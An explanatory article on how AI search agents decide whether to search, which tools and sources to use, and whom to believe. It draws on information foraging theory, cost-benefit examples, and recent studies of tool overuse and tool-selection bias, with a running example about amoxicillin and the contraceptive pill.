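# How AI agents choose their information sources and whom they trust

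## What does an AI agent decide when it looks something up?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) working in a loop. It calls tools, reads what they return, and then either calls more tools or answers. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a calculator. The most familiar agents are chatbots that search the web before replying. Deep research agents run the same loop for longer and may make dozens of tool calls for a single question.

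An AI agent that looks something up chooses where to look and which findings to believe. It can look in its own memory (what the model retained from training), on the open web, or in a specialist database. For a program, believing a finding need only mean basing the answer on it. Scholars studied both choices in people first. Researchers who study human search use the term "information scent" for the cues, such as a title, that help people guess what a page contains before they open it. Philosophers discuss the second choice under the term "testimony", which covers any report from someone else offered as a reason to believe something.

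### A question about two medicines

Suppose a woman tells an agent that her dentist has prescribed amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, and asks whether she can take it with her combined contraceptive pill, which contains an estrogen and a progestogen. The actual official documents on the two medicines point toward different answers.

To look something up, a model writes a call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the values to feed it, such as a query. Other software then runs the call. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in *Tool use with Claude* that this software is either the developer's own application or, for tools such as web search, Anthropic's servers. The result is added to the model's context, the text it can read at one time, and the model continues from there. *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent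 of this type. It writes out some reasoning at each step, and both the reasoning and the tool results stay in its context, so every step can build on the earlier ones.

### Choosing before there is any evidence

Along with the woman's question, the model receives a description of each tool, made up of a name, a text and a list of parameters. According to Anthropic's guide *Define tools*, the company's software puts these descriptions in the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. The guide calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform. It compares two descriptions of a tool that fetches stock prices. The good one explains which exchanges the tool covers, what currency the price is in, when to use the tool and what it will not return. The poor one is only "Gets the stock price for a ticker."

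Suppose the agent in the example has two tools, a web search and a query tool for a database of official drug labels. It first decides whether to use either. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether to bring an umbrella. The agent might call a weather tool, answer from general knowledge, or ask where the user is. The agent has the same options with the woman's question. It could use a tool, ask which pill she takes, or answer right away, since antibiotics and the pill are an old subject that the model's training data surely covered.

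An AI agent that can choose whether to search has to judge whether its memory is good enough before it has anything to compare that memory with. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts and science fundamentals. The guidance companies publish does not quite settle when to search. For example, a drug interaction looks like stable science, but agencies revise their advice on such interactions. Developers can influence the choice with an instruction. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still offers an older interface in which the model always searches first, while in its newer one the model decides based on the request.

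If the agent decides to look something up, it must pick a tool, and it chooses mostly by the tools' descriptions. Anthropic reports that agents can get confused when tools overlap in function or have a vague purpose. If a drug-label database is described only as "queries drug data", the model has little reason to prefer it to a web search.

A tool is also different from a source. The source is the person, organization, site or database that a piece of information comes from, and the tool only delivers it. One web search can return results from a government agency, a pharmacy chain, a newspaper and an anonymous forum user. When an agent picks the label database, though, it has very nearly picked the source as well. Developers who build their own search tools can show the model the source of each result. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Search results*, each result carries its own source and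 title, and a citation repeats them.

The agent then decides how to word its query. "Amoxicillin birth control failure" and "amoxicillin combined oral contraceptive evidence review" both fairly represent the woman's question, but they would probably return rather different pages. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, it noticed that the model was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results and made performance worse. The company corrected this by improving the tool description. Such a fault is hard for the agent to notice while searching, because the results don't show what a better query would have found.

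People sometimes make part of the choice in advance. Developers who use OpenAI's search tool can list up to 100 sites to allow or block. OpenAI's example, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows medical databases and health agencies and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

### Choosing once the results are in

The first search results add a little to what the agent has from its memory and a few descriptions. A result in Anthropic's tool has an address, a title, the date of the last update and some content. The search engine behind InfoAgent returned a title, an address and a snippet of about 20 words from the page. Zhang and colleagues found that these snippets usually held too little to answer the query, so they had their search tool fetch each page and had a language model condense the relevant passages into at most 128 tokens (somewhat under 100 words). For nearly 15%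 of websites, anti-bot measures kept the tool from fetching the main text, so it used the engine's snippet instead.

The agent uses this limited information to pick which pages to open, and it may not read all of a page it opens. InfoAgent's browsing tool returns one long passage, the one that best matches the page's title. OpenAI's tool lets its reasoning models open a page and also search within it. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write a small program that filters the results before they reach its context. This saves space, but the agent never reads what the filter drops. Which part the agent reads matters a good deal for the woman's question, because one of the best documents on it is a very long table of medical conditions and medicines. Ordinary antibiotics take up a single row, and a passage from elsewhere in the table would be useless to her.

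The agent then has to decide whom to believe and when to stop searching. Anthropic says a single fact typically takes one to three searches and a comparison takes ten or more. Developers can cap the number. The training examples for InfoAgent, built from deliberately obscure questions, average about 20 tool calls each. An agent that treats the woman's question as a request for a single fact may well stop at the first official page it opens, and so never have to choose between sources.

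The two groups of choices are clearly separate only on the first pass. After seeing results, the model can write a new query or switch to the other tool based on what it has read. But a model that answers from memory never reaches that point, and if an agent searches only once, a poor query affects everything it sees.

### Authority, reliability, popularity and rank

Four properties of a source are easy to run together when deciding whom to believe.

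Authority is a source's standing to settle a question, whether through expertise, through an official role or because it keeps the record. In the example, two sources have plenty of it. One is the official US label for Amoxil, a brand of amoxicillin, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, revised in May 2024, states in a section on oral contraceptives that the drug may affect gut bacteria, so that the body reabsorbs less estrogen and the combined pill works less well. The other is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which issues criteria that help clinicians match patients with contraceptives. The CDC's *Appendix D*, from the 2024 edition, puts broad-spectrum antibiotics in category 1, meaning no restriction on using the pill, and adds that most of them do not affect how well it works. It singles out rifampin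 and rifabutin, two drugs against tuberculosis and related infections, as exceptions. The FDA's "may" and the CDC's "most do not" are compatible, but a woman deciding whether to use condoms for two weeks would take opposite advice from them.

A source's reliability is how often its claims about a given kind of question are true, so it can vary from one kind of question to another. A drug label, for example, can be the best place to look up a dose but a weaker guide to a disputed interaction. The label's section on contraceptives describes a mechanism and cites no study, whereas the CDC's entry is based on more than thirty references. A recent review, *Cardiovascular Safety of Hormonal Contraception* (2026), supports the CDC's position, finding that most antibiotics outside the rifampin family have not been shown to reduce contraceptive effectiveness by a clinically meaningful amount.

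*Presence of Drug Interaction Between Penicillin and Hormonal Contraceptives in Women* (2025), a literature review on amoxicillin's family of drugs, describes a continuing controversy. It cites Aronson and Ferner, who analyzed reports of unintended pregnancies and found them seven times more frequent among women who combined antibiotics with hormonal contraceptives. They want doctors to warn patients. Another review, *A detailed review of pharmacokinetics/pharmacodynamics of progestogens in oral contraception* (2026), notes that the clinical worry rests mostly on case reports and surveys, which suffer from faulty recall. The CDC's position looks better supported, but reaching that view requires comparing the studies, because the two agencies' names don't help to decide between them.

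Popularity, meaning how many people hold or repeat a claim, favors the warning on this question. The review of progestogens describes misconceptions about such interactions as common among women, health care providers and pharmacists, and reports that most pharmacists recommend a backup method during a course of antibiotics. An agent that counted pages for and against would therefore probably accept the warning, even if many of those pages had copied the advice from one another.

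Search rank is a page's position in the list of results. *A Survey of Large Language Model Empowered Agents for Recommendation and Search* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) divides ranking into three stages. A fast, coarse matching step cuts millions of candidates to hundreds. A more careful ranking model then picks about ten, and a final re-ranking adjusts their order for other aims, including diversity, freshness and business goals. The first two stages estimate whether a page is relevant to the query, and a false page can still be relevant. If a pharmacy chain updated its article on antibiotics and birth control last week, that article could easily rank above both agencies' pages.

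In this example, authority, reliability, popularity and search rank don't all favor the same source. Both agencies have authority, but the CDC is probably more reliable on this point. The pharmacists' advice is the most popular, and the chain's article ranks first. An agent that judged reliability by rank or popularity would tell the woman to take extra precautions, and so would one that trusted the drug's official label above everything else. A list of approved sites would not solve the problem, because any sensible list would include both agencies.

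### How training could shape these choices

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The model learns claims and site names better when they occur often, so it could retain a much-repeated warning better than a correction in an appendix.

Preference training uses pairs of responses, with one marked as better, to make a model produce the better kind more often. If the people marking the responses seldom open the cited links and prefer answers that cite well-known institutions, a model could learn to cite such institutions whether or not they answer the question.

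Reinforcement learning has a model try different actions and adjusts it towards those that score higher. InfoAgent began as a general model, Qwen3-14B, which was trained first to imitate worked examples of long searches and then with reinforcement learning. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy of 1.0% for the original model, 4.7% after imitation and 15.3% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could also strengthen any shortcut that happens to raise the score. InfoAgent's training questions all start from Wikipedia entries, so a model trained on them might learn to rely on Wikipedia for answers.

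### What the user gets to see

The woman sees only a few sentences and perhaps two links. OpenAI's citations show only the most relevant references, and the full list of addresses the model consulted is often longer. Developers can request that list and decide whether to show it to users. A citation from Anthropic's tool includes an address, a title and up to 150 characters of the cited text, about the length of the label's one sentence on how amoxicillin might weaken the pill.

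An agent could advise her to use a backup method and link to the FDA's label, or tell her that she doesn't need one and link to the CDC's table. Either link would take her to a genuine official document that supports the answer. She could not tell from that document whether the agent had also opened the other one or had stopped after a single search.

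## When is a cheap source the sensible choice?

An agent that answers the woman's question after a single search saves time and money, but it may miss the CDC's table. Whether it stopped too early depends on how much time and money a second search would have taken and how much it was likely to add. Information foraging theory deals with this kind of trade-off. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, adapted it from optimal foraging theory, which biologists and anthropologists use to work out how an animal or a hunter should spend time to gain the most energy. Their version replaces energy with useful information.

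Pirolli and Card's main example was Scatter/Gather, a program for browsing large document collections. It sorted a collection into about ten clusters of similar documents and showed some typical words and three titles from each. The user could pool the promising clusters and have the program split them into ten new ones, or open a cluster and read its list of titles. Pirolli and Card's models describe the best strategy in a given environment, which people with limited time and knowledge may only approximate.

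### When to move on

Useful information tends to come in clumps, such as a website or a list of search results, and foraging theorists call each clump a patch. A forager spends some time getting to a patch and then some time working in it. If all patches are alike, the rate of gain is

R = g(t) / (b + t)

Here b is the time it takes to reach a patch, t is the time the forager spends there, and g(t) is the total gain from the patch in time t. The formula is a simple case of Holling's disc equation, an older result from ecology, which divides total gain by the total time spent searching and handling.

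Suppose every website has four useful pages, each of which takes one unit of time to read. They yield 5, 3, 2 and 1 units of information, because the later pages partly repeat the earlier ones.

| Pages read | Total gain | Rate if b = 1 | Rate if b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 8 | **2.67** | 1.14 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.50 | **1.25** |
| 4 | 11 | 2.20 | 1.22 |

A reader who needs one unit of time to reach a site (b = 1) does best to leave after two pages, and one who needs five units (b = 5) does best to leave after three. Under Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976), a forager should leave a patch when the patch's current yield drops to the average rate for the whole trip, including travel. When b = 1, the reader has averaged 2.67 per unit of time after two pages, and the third page would add only 2. When b = 5, the average after two pages is just 1.14, so the third page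 is worth reading. The fourth would add 1, which is less than the average of 1.25 after three pages.

Charnov also showed that foragers should spend less time in each patch as the environment gets richer. Pirolli and Card used this to predict what better ranking would do for Scatter/Gather. The program listed the titles in a cluster in no useful order, so relevant ones turned up at a steady rate and a user had no reason to stop partway. With the most relevant titles at the top, users would find more per minute and leave each cluster sooner. In the example, if better ranking shifts the 11 units so that the pages yield 7, 2, 1 and 1, a reader with b = 1 should leave after the first page. Reading only the top result from a good search engine can therefore be sensible. However, Pirolli and Card measured gain by the number of relevant documents collected, and a relevant document can be wrong.

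### What to read at all

A forager also has to decide which finds are worth its time. Pirolli and Card borrowed a rule for this from biologists' models of diet. An item's profitability is its expected net gain divided by the time it takes to handle. The forager ranks the kinds of item by profitability and works down the list, adding a kind only if its profitability is at least the average rate of gain from the better kinds alone. That average also counts the time it takes to find them.

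A poor source can be a sensible choice when good ones are hard to reach. Suppose a student needs three minutes to find a good review article and two minutes to get 10 units of information out of it, a rate of 2 units per minute. A forum thread gives 3 units for three minutes of reading, or 1 per minute, so the student should skip every thread, however many turn up. Pirolli and Card compare this to junk mail, which doesn't become worth reading just because more of it arrives. But if review articles became so rare that each took 18 minutes to find, the student's rate would drop to 0.5 per minute, and the threads would be worth reading.

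*Information foraging, interface design, and human factors*, by Kang and Cui, describes a test of this rule from Pirolli and Card's *Information foraging* (1999), the fullest statement of the theory. Adults from Xerox's research center or Stanford used Scatter/Gather to collect articles on set topics. On hard topics, which had an average of 46 relevant documents, they picked an average of 1.38 clusters, while the model predicted 1. They picked 1.63 on medium topics (303 documents), where the model also predicted 1, and 2.25 on easy topics (865 documents), where it predicted 2. People picked slightly more clusters than the model predicted, but they did pick more on easy topics, as it predicted.

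Before opening a page, a searcher doesn't have the numbers these rules require and has to rely instead on information scent, such as the wording of a title or link. In a study of eight recorded web sessions, Card, Pirolli and colleagues found that scent strongly affected the path people took.

The 1999 model calculates scent by starting with the odds that a page is relevant and multiplying them by a factor for each cue. Say one page in ten would help the woman, so the odds are 1 to 9. If "amoxicillin" is six times as common in the titles of helpful pages as in those of unhelpful ones, and "contraceptive" is three times as common, a title with both words raises the odds to 18 to 9, or about 67%. The calculation assumes that the cues are independent.

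The words in a title mostly indicate a page's topic. An outdated warning and a careful rebuttal of it could have nearly the same title, and therefore the same scent. The CDC's table has hardly any scent because its title is *Appendix D*.

### The nearest source

Library researchers noticed long ago that convenience strongly influences where people look for information. They call this the principle of least effort, which they know mainly from the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. He argued in 1949 that people try to keep down the work they expect to do over time. Applied to information, the principle means that people use the most convenient source and stop at the first acceptable answer.

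Some of the most cited evidence comes from studies of engineers. *Criteria for selection of an information source* (Allen and Gerstberger, 1967) found that how much engineers used a channel depended most on how accessible they thought it was. They considered quality later, when screening what they could already reach. The more experience they had with a channel, the more accessible they thought it was. *Criteria used by research and development engineers* (Gerstberger and Allen, 1968) reported that a channel's technical quality was unrelated to its use.

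A related paper, *The Problem of Internal Consulting in Research and Development Organizations* (Allen, Gerstenfeld and Gerstberger, 1968), followed 19 engineers in two divisions of a large aerospace company. Every week for 15 weeks, the engineers filled in a form describing their progress on a technical problem and two searches for information they had made. They reported 111 searches in total. They went first to written material 39 times and to colleagues in their laboratory, outside their own project team, 31 times. If their first choices had matched their overall use of sources, these numbers would have been about 25 and 42.

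In interviews, the engineers said that asking a colleague for help meant admitting ignorance to someone they would have to keep working with. One said that people used the literature "to keep other people from knowing how little you know." Distance can't be the main reason they avoided asking, since these colleagues worked in the same laboratory.

The colleagues the engineers avoided were probably worth asking. In another study in the same paper, pairs of teams worked on identical problems, and government specialists judged which solution was better. The engineers with the better solutions had consulted an average of 2.5 people from outside both their project and their specialty, compared with 0.125 for the others. There were only eight pairs, and good engineers may simply know more people, so this doesn't prove that the advice improved the solutions. But it suggests that the engineers avoided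 a useful source because using it would have burdened them personally, while a worse design would mostly have hurt their employer.

It remains unclear how far this extends to other people and tasks. *The quality versus accessibility debate revisited* describes three rival models, in which people choose sources by accessibility alone, by quality alone, or by both.

### A search for 1 or a database for 6

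Suppose a web search takes one unit of money or time, such as a cent or a few seconds, and gives the right answer 70% of the time, while a specialist database takes six units and gives the right answer 98% of the time.

Web search yields 0.70 correct answers per unit of budget, against about 0.16 for the database. With a budget of 60 and an endless supply of questions, 60 web searches would yield about 42 right answers, while ten database queries would use the same budget and yield about 10. But the web searches would also produce about 18 wrong answers, which this measure doesn't count.

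To count them, let V be the value of a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one, both in the same units as the cost. The expected value of each option is then

search: 0.70V − 0.30L − 1

database: 0.98V − 0.02L − 6

The database is better when 0.28(V + L) is greater than 5, that is, when V + L is above about 17.9. Here 5 is the database's extra cost and 0.28 is its extra chance of being right. V and L are added because replacing a wrong answer with a right one both gains V and avoids L. The table keeps V at 10 and varies only the loss, L.

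| Loss from a wrong answer | Expected value of search | Expected value of database | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.8 | search |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | search |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.6 | database |
| 90 | −21.0 | 2.0 | database |

The number of correct answers per unit of cost is the same in every row. Search is the sensible choice for small matters, such as the year a film came out. In the last row, search is worse than giving no answer, so an agent without access to the database should tell the user it doesn't know.

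The threshold depends on both sources. If search were right 90% of the time, the database would be worth using only when V + L exceeded 62.5. If instead the database cost only 2, the threshold would be about 3.6.

One could adjust the rate by subtracting the losses from wrong answers before dividing by cost. The adjusted rate accounts for how bad errors are compared with how good right answers are, but it still ignores the overall size of the stakes. When V and L are both 10, search yields 4 per unit of cost and the database yields 1.6. When they are both 1,000, search yields 400 and the database 160. An agent that maximises this rate would choose search in both cases, even though in the second the database is worth 555 more on that one question.

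The rate-maximiser assumes there is always another equally valuable question on which to spend the five units it saved. That is about right for a bird among berry bushes, but the woman has only one question about her pill. Pirolli and Card state that they assume a forager who maximises long-term average gain, and they mention an exception among human hunters. When the chance of finding food varies a lot, hunters have worked in groups and accepted a lower average to reduce the risk of going several days without food.

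For the woman, the harm also depends on which way the agent is wrong. If it wrongly tells her to take extra precautions, she uses condoms for two weeks unnecessarily, but if it wrongly tells her that she needn't bother, she could become pregnant. An agent could reasonably want much better evidence before telling her that she can skip the precautions than before telling her to take them.

An agent can also search first and use the database only when the result looks doubtful. If it could recognize every wrong search result, it would use the database for 30% of questions, at an average cost of 2.8. Assuming the database is just as accurate on the questions where search fails, the agent would be right 99.4% of the time, with a lower cost and higher accuracy than if it always used the database. If it couldn't recognize wrong results at all and picked 30% of questions at random, the average cost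 would be the same, but it would be right only 78.4% of the time. Most of the benefit of searching first therefore comes from recognizing bad results.

Repeating the search helps less than one might expect. On a yes-or-no question, five independent searches would cost 5, and their majority answer would be right about 84% of the time. Web searches are rarely independent, though, because pages copy one another.

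People don't make such choices especially well, even when they know the numbers. In the experiment in *Multi-Source Information Acquisition with Optional Stopping* (1969), participants chose between two answers and could first buy information from three sources. Each source had a known, fixed ability to tell the answers apart, and the researchers varied the prices. In one version, a miss cost three times as much as a false alarm. Participants bought less information than an ideal statistical decision-maker would have.

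### When the searcher is a program

An agent uses tokens, tool calls and time to consult a source. Developers or users pay the bill and users do the waiting, so the agent doesn't bear these burdens the way the engineers bore embarrassment. They affect what the agent does only if training, instructions or a cap on calls makes the agent account for them.

Some of foraging theory still applies quite well to agents. Opening another page or writing a new query takes an agent about one call, so its b is low, and by the marginal value theorem it should quickly abandon a list of results that has stopped yielding useful information. The diet rule is harder to apply because no tool is labelled as 70% or 98% accurate, and the agent has to judge from descriptions, titles and snippets. Unlike a foraging animal, which soon finds out whether a berry was good, an agent often isn't told whether its answer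 was right. Even if it were told, it couldn't use that information next time without some memory across conversations.

The biggest difference is who suffers from a wrong answer. Someone who looks up her own medicine has reason to be careful, but an agent won't necessarily consider the harm to her. Suppose that in training an agent scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a small penalty for each unit of cost. With the numbers above, using the database scores higher if the penalty is below 0.056 per unit, and using search scores higher above that. This cutoff is the same for every question, so a lighter penalty would teach the agent to consult the database even for film dates, and a heavier one would teach it to rely on search even for drug interactions. For the agent to choose differently when the stakes are higher, its designers would have to include the stakes in the score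 or in its instructions.

Pirolli and Card had already analyzed whole sequences of choices rather than single ones. They gave their model of Scatter/Gather a deadline and calculated the best action at each point by working backward from the end. Early on, with plenty of time and few relevant documents in each cluster, the best action was to regroup the clusters. Later, or once the clusters held enough relevant documents, it was to open them and collect titles.

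Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, describe an AI agent's search in a similar way. At each step the agent either reads the next document in a list it already has, which they call "select", or creates a new list, usually with a new query, and reads the first document in that ("spawn"). The total score is

Σ w(t) · r(t)

where r(t) is the reward for the document read at step t and w(t) is the weight given to finds at that step. For an agent with a budget of J documents, w(t) is 1 up to step J and 0 afterward.

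Huo and colleagues used this to compare four search policies on a standard test collection, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether each document was relevant and GPT-5 writing new queries. The first and simplest policy read down a single list. The second wrote a batch of alternative queries at the start and moved between their results, favoring any list that had just produced a relevant document. The third always read the newest list and wrote a new query after finding five irrelevant documents, a crude version of Charnov's rule. The fourth did the same until it reached a limit on new queries, then went back to the unread documents in the old lists.

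In one test, each run ended after 20, 30 or 50 irrelevant documents in a row. The policy that used a batch of queries found the largest number of relevant documents at every limit and with all four retrieval methods. It also read more documents, partly because each relevant document reset the count. Reading down a single list was always the least efficient policy, much as foraging theory predicts. The retrieval method mattered about as much as the policy.

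This framework treats search as a series of decisions with costs, but Huo and colleagues charge one unit for each document the model judges, whatever its length, and treat retrieval as free. The web search priced at 1 and the database priced at 6 would therefore cost the same. Their experiments reward relevance, so an agent would get the full reward for a relevant page that repeats an outdated warning about amoxicillin. Their formula does allow other rewards, and a designer could put in real prices along with V and L. But someone would then have to know which answers are true and how much harm each error would do, which is much harder than judging relevance.

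### Farming instead of foraging

In *Information Farming*, Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue that foraging is becoming the wrong model of how people find information with generative AI. They compare the change to the Neolithic Revolution, when hunter-gatherers took up farming. Someone writing about the laws of information retrieval used to run many queries, open papers and follow citations. Now she can prompt a system, ask it to add detail to its answer, cut what is too long and remove false citations. She spends her effort refining text in one place instead of moving between sources. Azzopardi and Roegiest expect this kind of farming to produce more information for less effort and to increasingly displace foraging.

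Azzopardi and Roegiest wrote a perspectives paper, in which they argue from the analogy and from other researchers' studies of users. Those studies show changes in behavior. For example, people write prompts that are longer and more conversational than search queries, and some check whether the citations they receive exist. Azzopardi and Roegiest also discuss risks, including less critical thinking and answers that increasingly mirror what the user already believes.

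The farming metaphor fits the user better than the agent. A person who orders a report from a deep research agent no longer has to move between sources, but the agent does, and it must still decide which pages to open and when to leave them. An agent that answers from memory is closer to farming because it doesn't visit any sources, though its memory still derives from texts that other people wrote. Azzopardi and Roegiest call foraging and farming complementary, and weeding shows why, since the woman would have to find the FDA's label and the CDC's table herself if she wanted to check the agent's advice about her pill.

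## What makes an agent search at all, and pick one tool over another?

An agent uses the fewest resources when it answers from memory. Calling a tool makes sense only if it improves accuracy enough to justify the extra resources, as with the choice between a web search and a database. A model should therefore search less on subjects it knows well, but in experiments published in 2026, models showed this tendency only weakly, if at all.

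### Looking up what it already knows

Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Tool Trap*, tested ten models on BrowseBench, a set of 1,500 questions about culture, technology, medicine, the environment and finance. They measured how often each model searched the web when its own knowledge was enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 24.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest, 52.9%. A reference to time or a phrase expressing doubt in the question could prompt a model to search needlessly for a fact that never changes.

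Guo and colleagues also measured how often the models adopted false information that their searches returned. The rates ranged from 28.0% to 67.7%, with the same two models at the extremes, and the ranking was nearly identical to the one for unnecessary searches. The models that searched needlessly most often were also the easiest to mislead, so their unnecessary searches could well replace right answers with wrong ones. The study is a three-page extended abstract that doesn't explain how the researchers determined what each model already knew, so the order of the models is probably more reliable than the exact rates. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

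Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, measured knowledge more directly, though in mathematics rather than web research. They had each model answer every problem 1,024 times without tools and used the share of right answers as a measure of its knowledge. Then they gave the model a Python interpreter to run short programs and counted its calls. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem where it had solved the problem more than 90% of the time without tools. It often made no calls on problems it had solved less than 20% of the time, and the same was true of Gemini 3.

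The extra calls didn't make the answers more accurate either. On easy arithmetic problems, the average accuracy of six leading models fell from 93.2% to 86.4% once they had the interpreter. Zeng and colleagues classed a problem as easy for a model if the model had done well on it without tools. Some of those good scores were probably luck, which may explain part of the drop. But Gemini 3 lost more than 11 percentage points, which seems too much for luck alone.

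Training helps explain why agents call tools so often. If the training score includes no penalty for tool calls, any call that improves the odds of a right answer even slightly is worth making. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem during reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. When they subtracted 0.05 per call from the score for a right answer, the average number of calls on three tests dropped from 5.1 to 1.7, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

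Guo and colleagues got a smaller improvement from preference training. They trained Qwen2.5-72B on 10,000 pairs of responses, one with a search and one without, and marked the response without a search as better whenever both gave the same answer. The rate of needless searches fell from 47.3% to 40.1%.

### Searching to confirm a guess

An agent that calls a search tool may still be relying on its memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026), by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, studied how much search contributes to scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The researchers gave each model four attempts per question without any tools and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions this way, and having tools added only 28.5 points, so it kept about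 60% of its score without them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with them, so it kept under 30% of its score.

Next, Fan and colleagues used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents, labeled to show which ones supported each answer. They removed the supporting documents and left the rest, some of which looked relevant. The agents could still search but could no longer find the evidence they needed. All six models did worse than they had with no tools. Their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

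The researchers also found that in more than half of the queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything the agent had retrieved. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, the agents used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents mostly guess an answer from memory and search for confirmation.

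The traced queries support this conclusion better than the experiment with missing documents does. In that experiment, the agents gave up many answers they could have got right from memory. An agent searching only for confirmation could have kept its first guess when it found none, and would then have scored about as well as without tools. Some of this may be reasonable caution, since an agent that declined to give an unsupported guess got no credit, while the agents without tools had to guess. Still, the result is worrying for questions like the one about amoxicillin. A model might recall the CDC's position correctly, find only pharmacists' warnings, and switch to the weaker answer.

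To test how well models search when they can't rely on memory, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model they tested scored below 2%. With tools, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, and nine of them did 27 to 36 points worse than on BrowseComp. People did about equally well on both sets, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. GLM 5.1 led the open models on BrowseComp with 68.0%, compared with 51.4% for DeepSeek v3.2, but on the new questions it fell behind DeepSeek, 33.9% to 37.6%.

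These findings are compatible with the needless searches, because a model may call the search tool out of habit and still write its queries around an answer it already has. The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent depends on what it finds.

### Questions that no search can answer

Sometimes neither memory nor the web has the answer. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), Xie, Gopinath and colleagues put together 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some were about the future, some had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others left out essential information, such as which Georgia the user meant when asking for its capital. The right response to the unanswerable questions was to decline, point out the problem or ask for more information.

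Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. It also lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models handled correctly, from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of searches for one model, o4-mini, from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and stopped improving after about seven, but the model kept getting worse at declining unanswerable ones.

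One reason may be that people seldom publish pages about what nobody knows. Of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% indicated that the question had no answer. Models declined to answer at least 89% of the time when they found only documents of this kind, but less than 20% of the time when they found only documents that seemed to support an answer. The documents probably don't account for the whole gap, because the questions in the two groups may also have differed in how obviously unanswerable they were.

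Xie and colleagues measured token use per correct response by adding the tokens a model wrote, a quarter of the tokens it read and 500 for each search, then dividing by the number of correct responses. By this measure, OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research used about 38,900 tokens, more than 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search. Across six models with search, adding examples of good refusals to the instructions raised correct handling of unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 63.4%, but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 71.4% to 69.6%.

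### Five tools for the same job

Once an agent decides to use a tool, it may have several that do the same thing. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models choose among them. The study used ten groups of five real tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers sell access to their services. The tools in each group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text. For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools could handle, and the researchers checked the requests by hand.

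Each model received every request five times, with the list of tools rotated so that each tool came first once. This makes it possible to tell a preference for a provider from a preference for a place in the list. Blankenstein and colleagues measured both with the total variation distance from an even split:

δ = ½ Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

K is the number of tools and pᵢ is the share of requests that went to tool i. Suppose five tools get 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the requests. An even split would give each of them 20%, so the first is 40 points above its even share and the other four are each 10 points below theirs. These differences add up to 80 points, and half of that is 40 points, or 0.4. This means 40% of the requests would have to go to a different tool to make the split even. With five tools, the distance ranges from 0 to 0.8.

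The combined score is the average of the distance for providers and the distance for list positions.

| Model | Provider | Position | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
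| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The combined scores, on a scale that goes up to 0.8, make the models' preferences look milder than they are because they average the provider and position scores. An agent that always used the same provider would score 0.8 for providers and 0 for positions, because the rotation would move its favorite through all five places. An agent that always took the first tool in the list would score 0 for providers and 0.8 for positions. Both would have a combined score of 0.4, only slightly more than most of these models got.

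In some groups, including the one for converting addresses to map coordinates, every model sent most of its requests to a single provider. Where no provider stood out, models tended to rely more on list order. Most models favored the same tools, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo and ToolLLaMA differed noticeably. Rewording the instructions changed which tools a model favored but didn't make it choose evenly among them.

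### Where the preferences come from

Blankenstein and colleagues tested how well seven features of a tool, including its age, the length of its description and the number of promotional words, predicted how often models picked it. The best predictor was how closely the description matched the request in meaning, but all seven together explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's choices.

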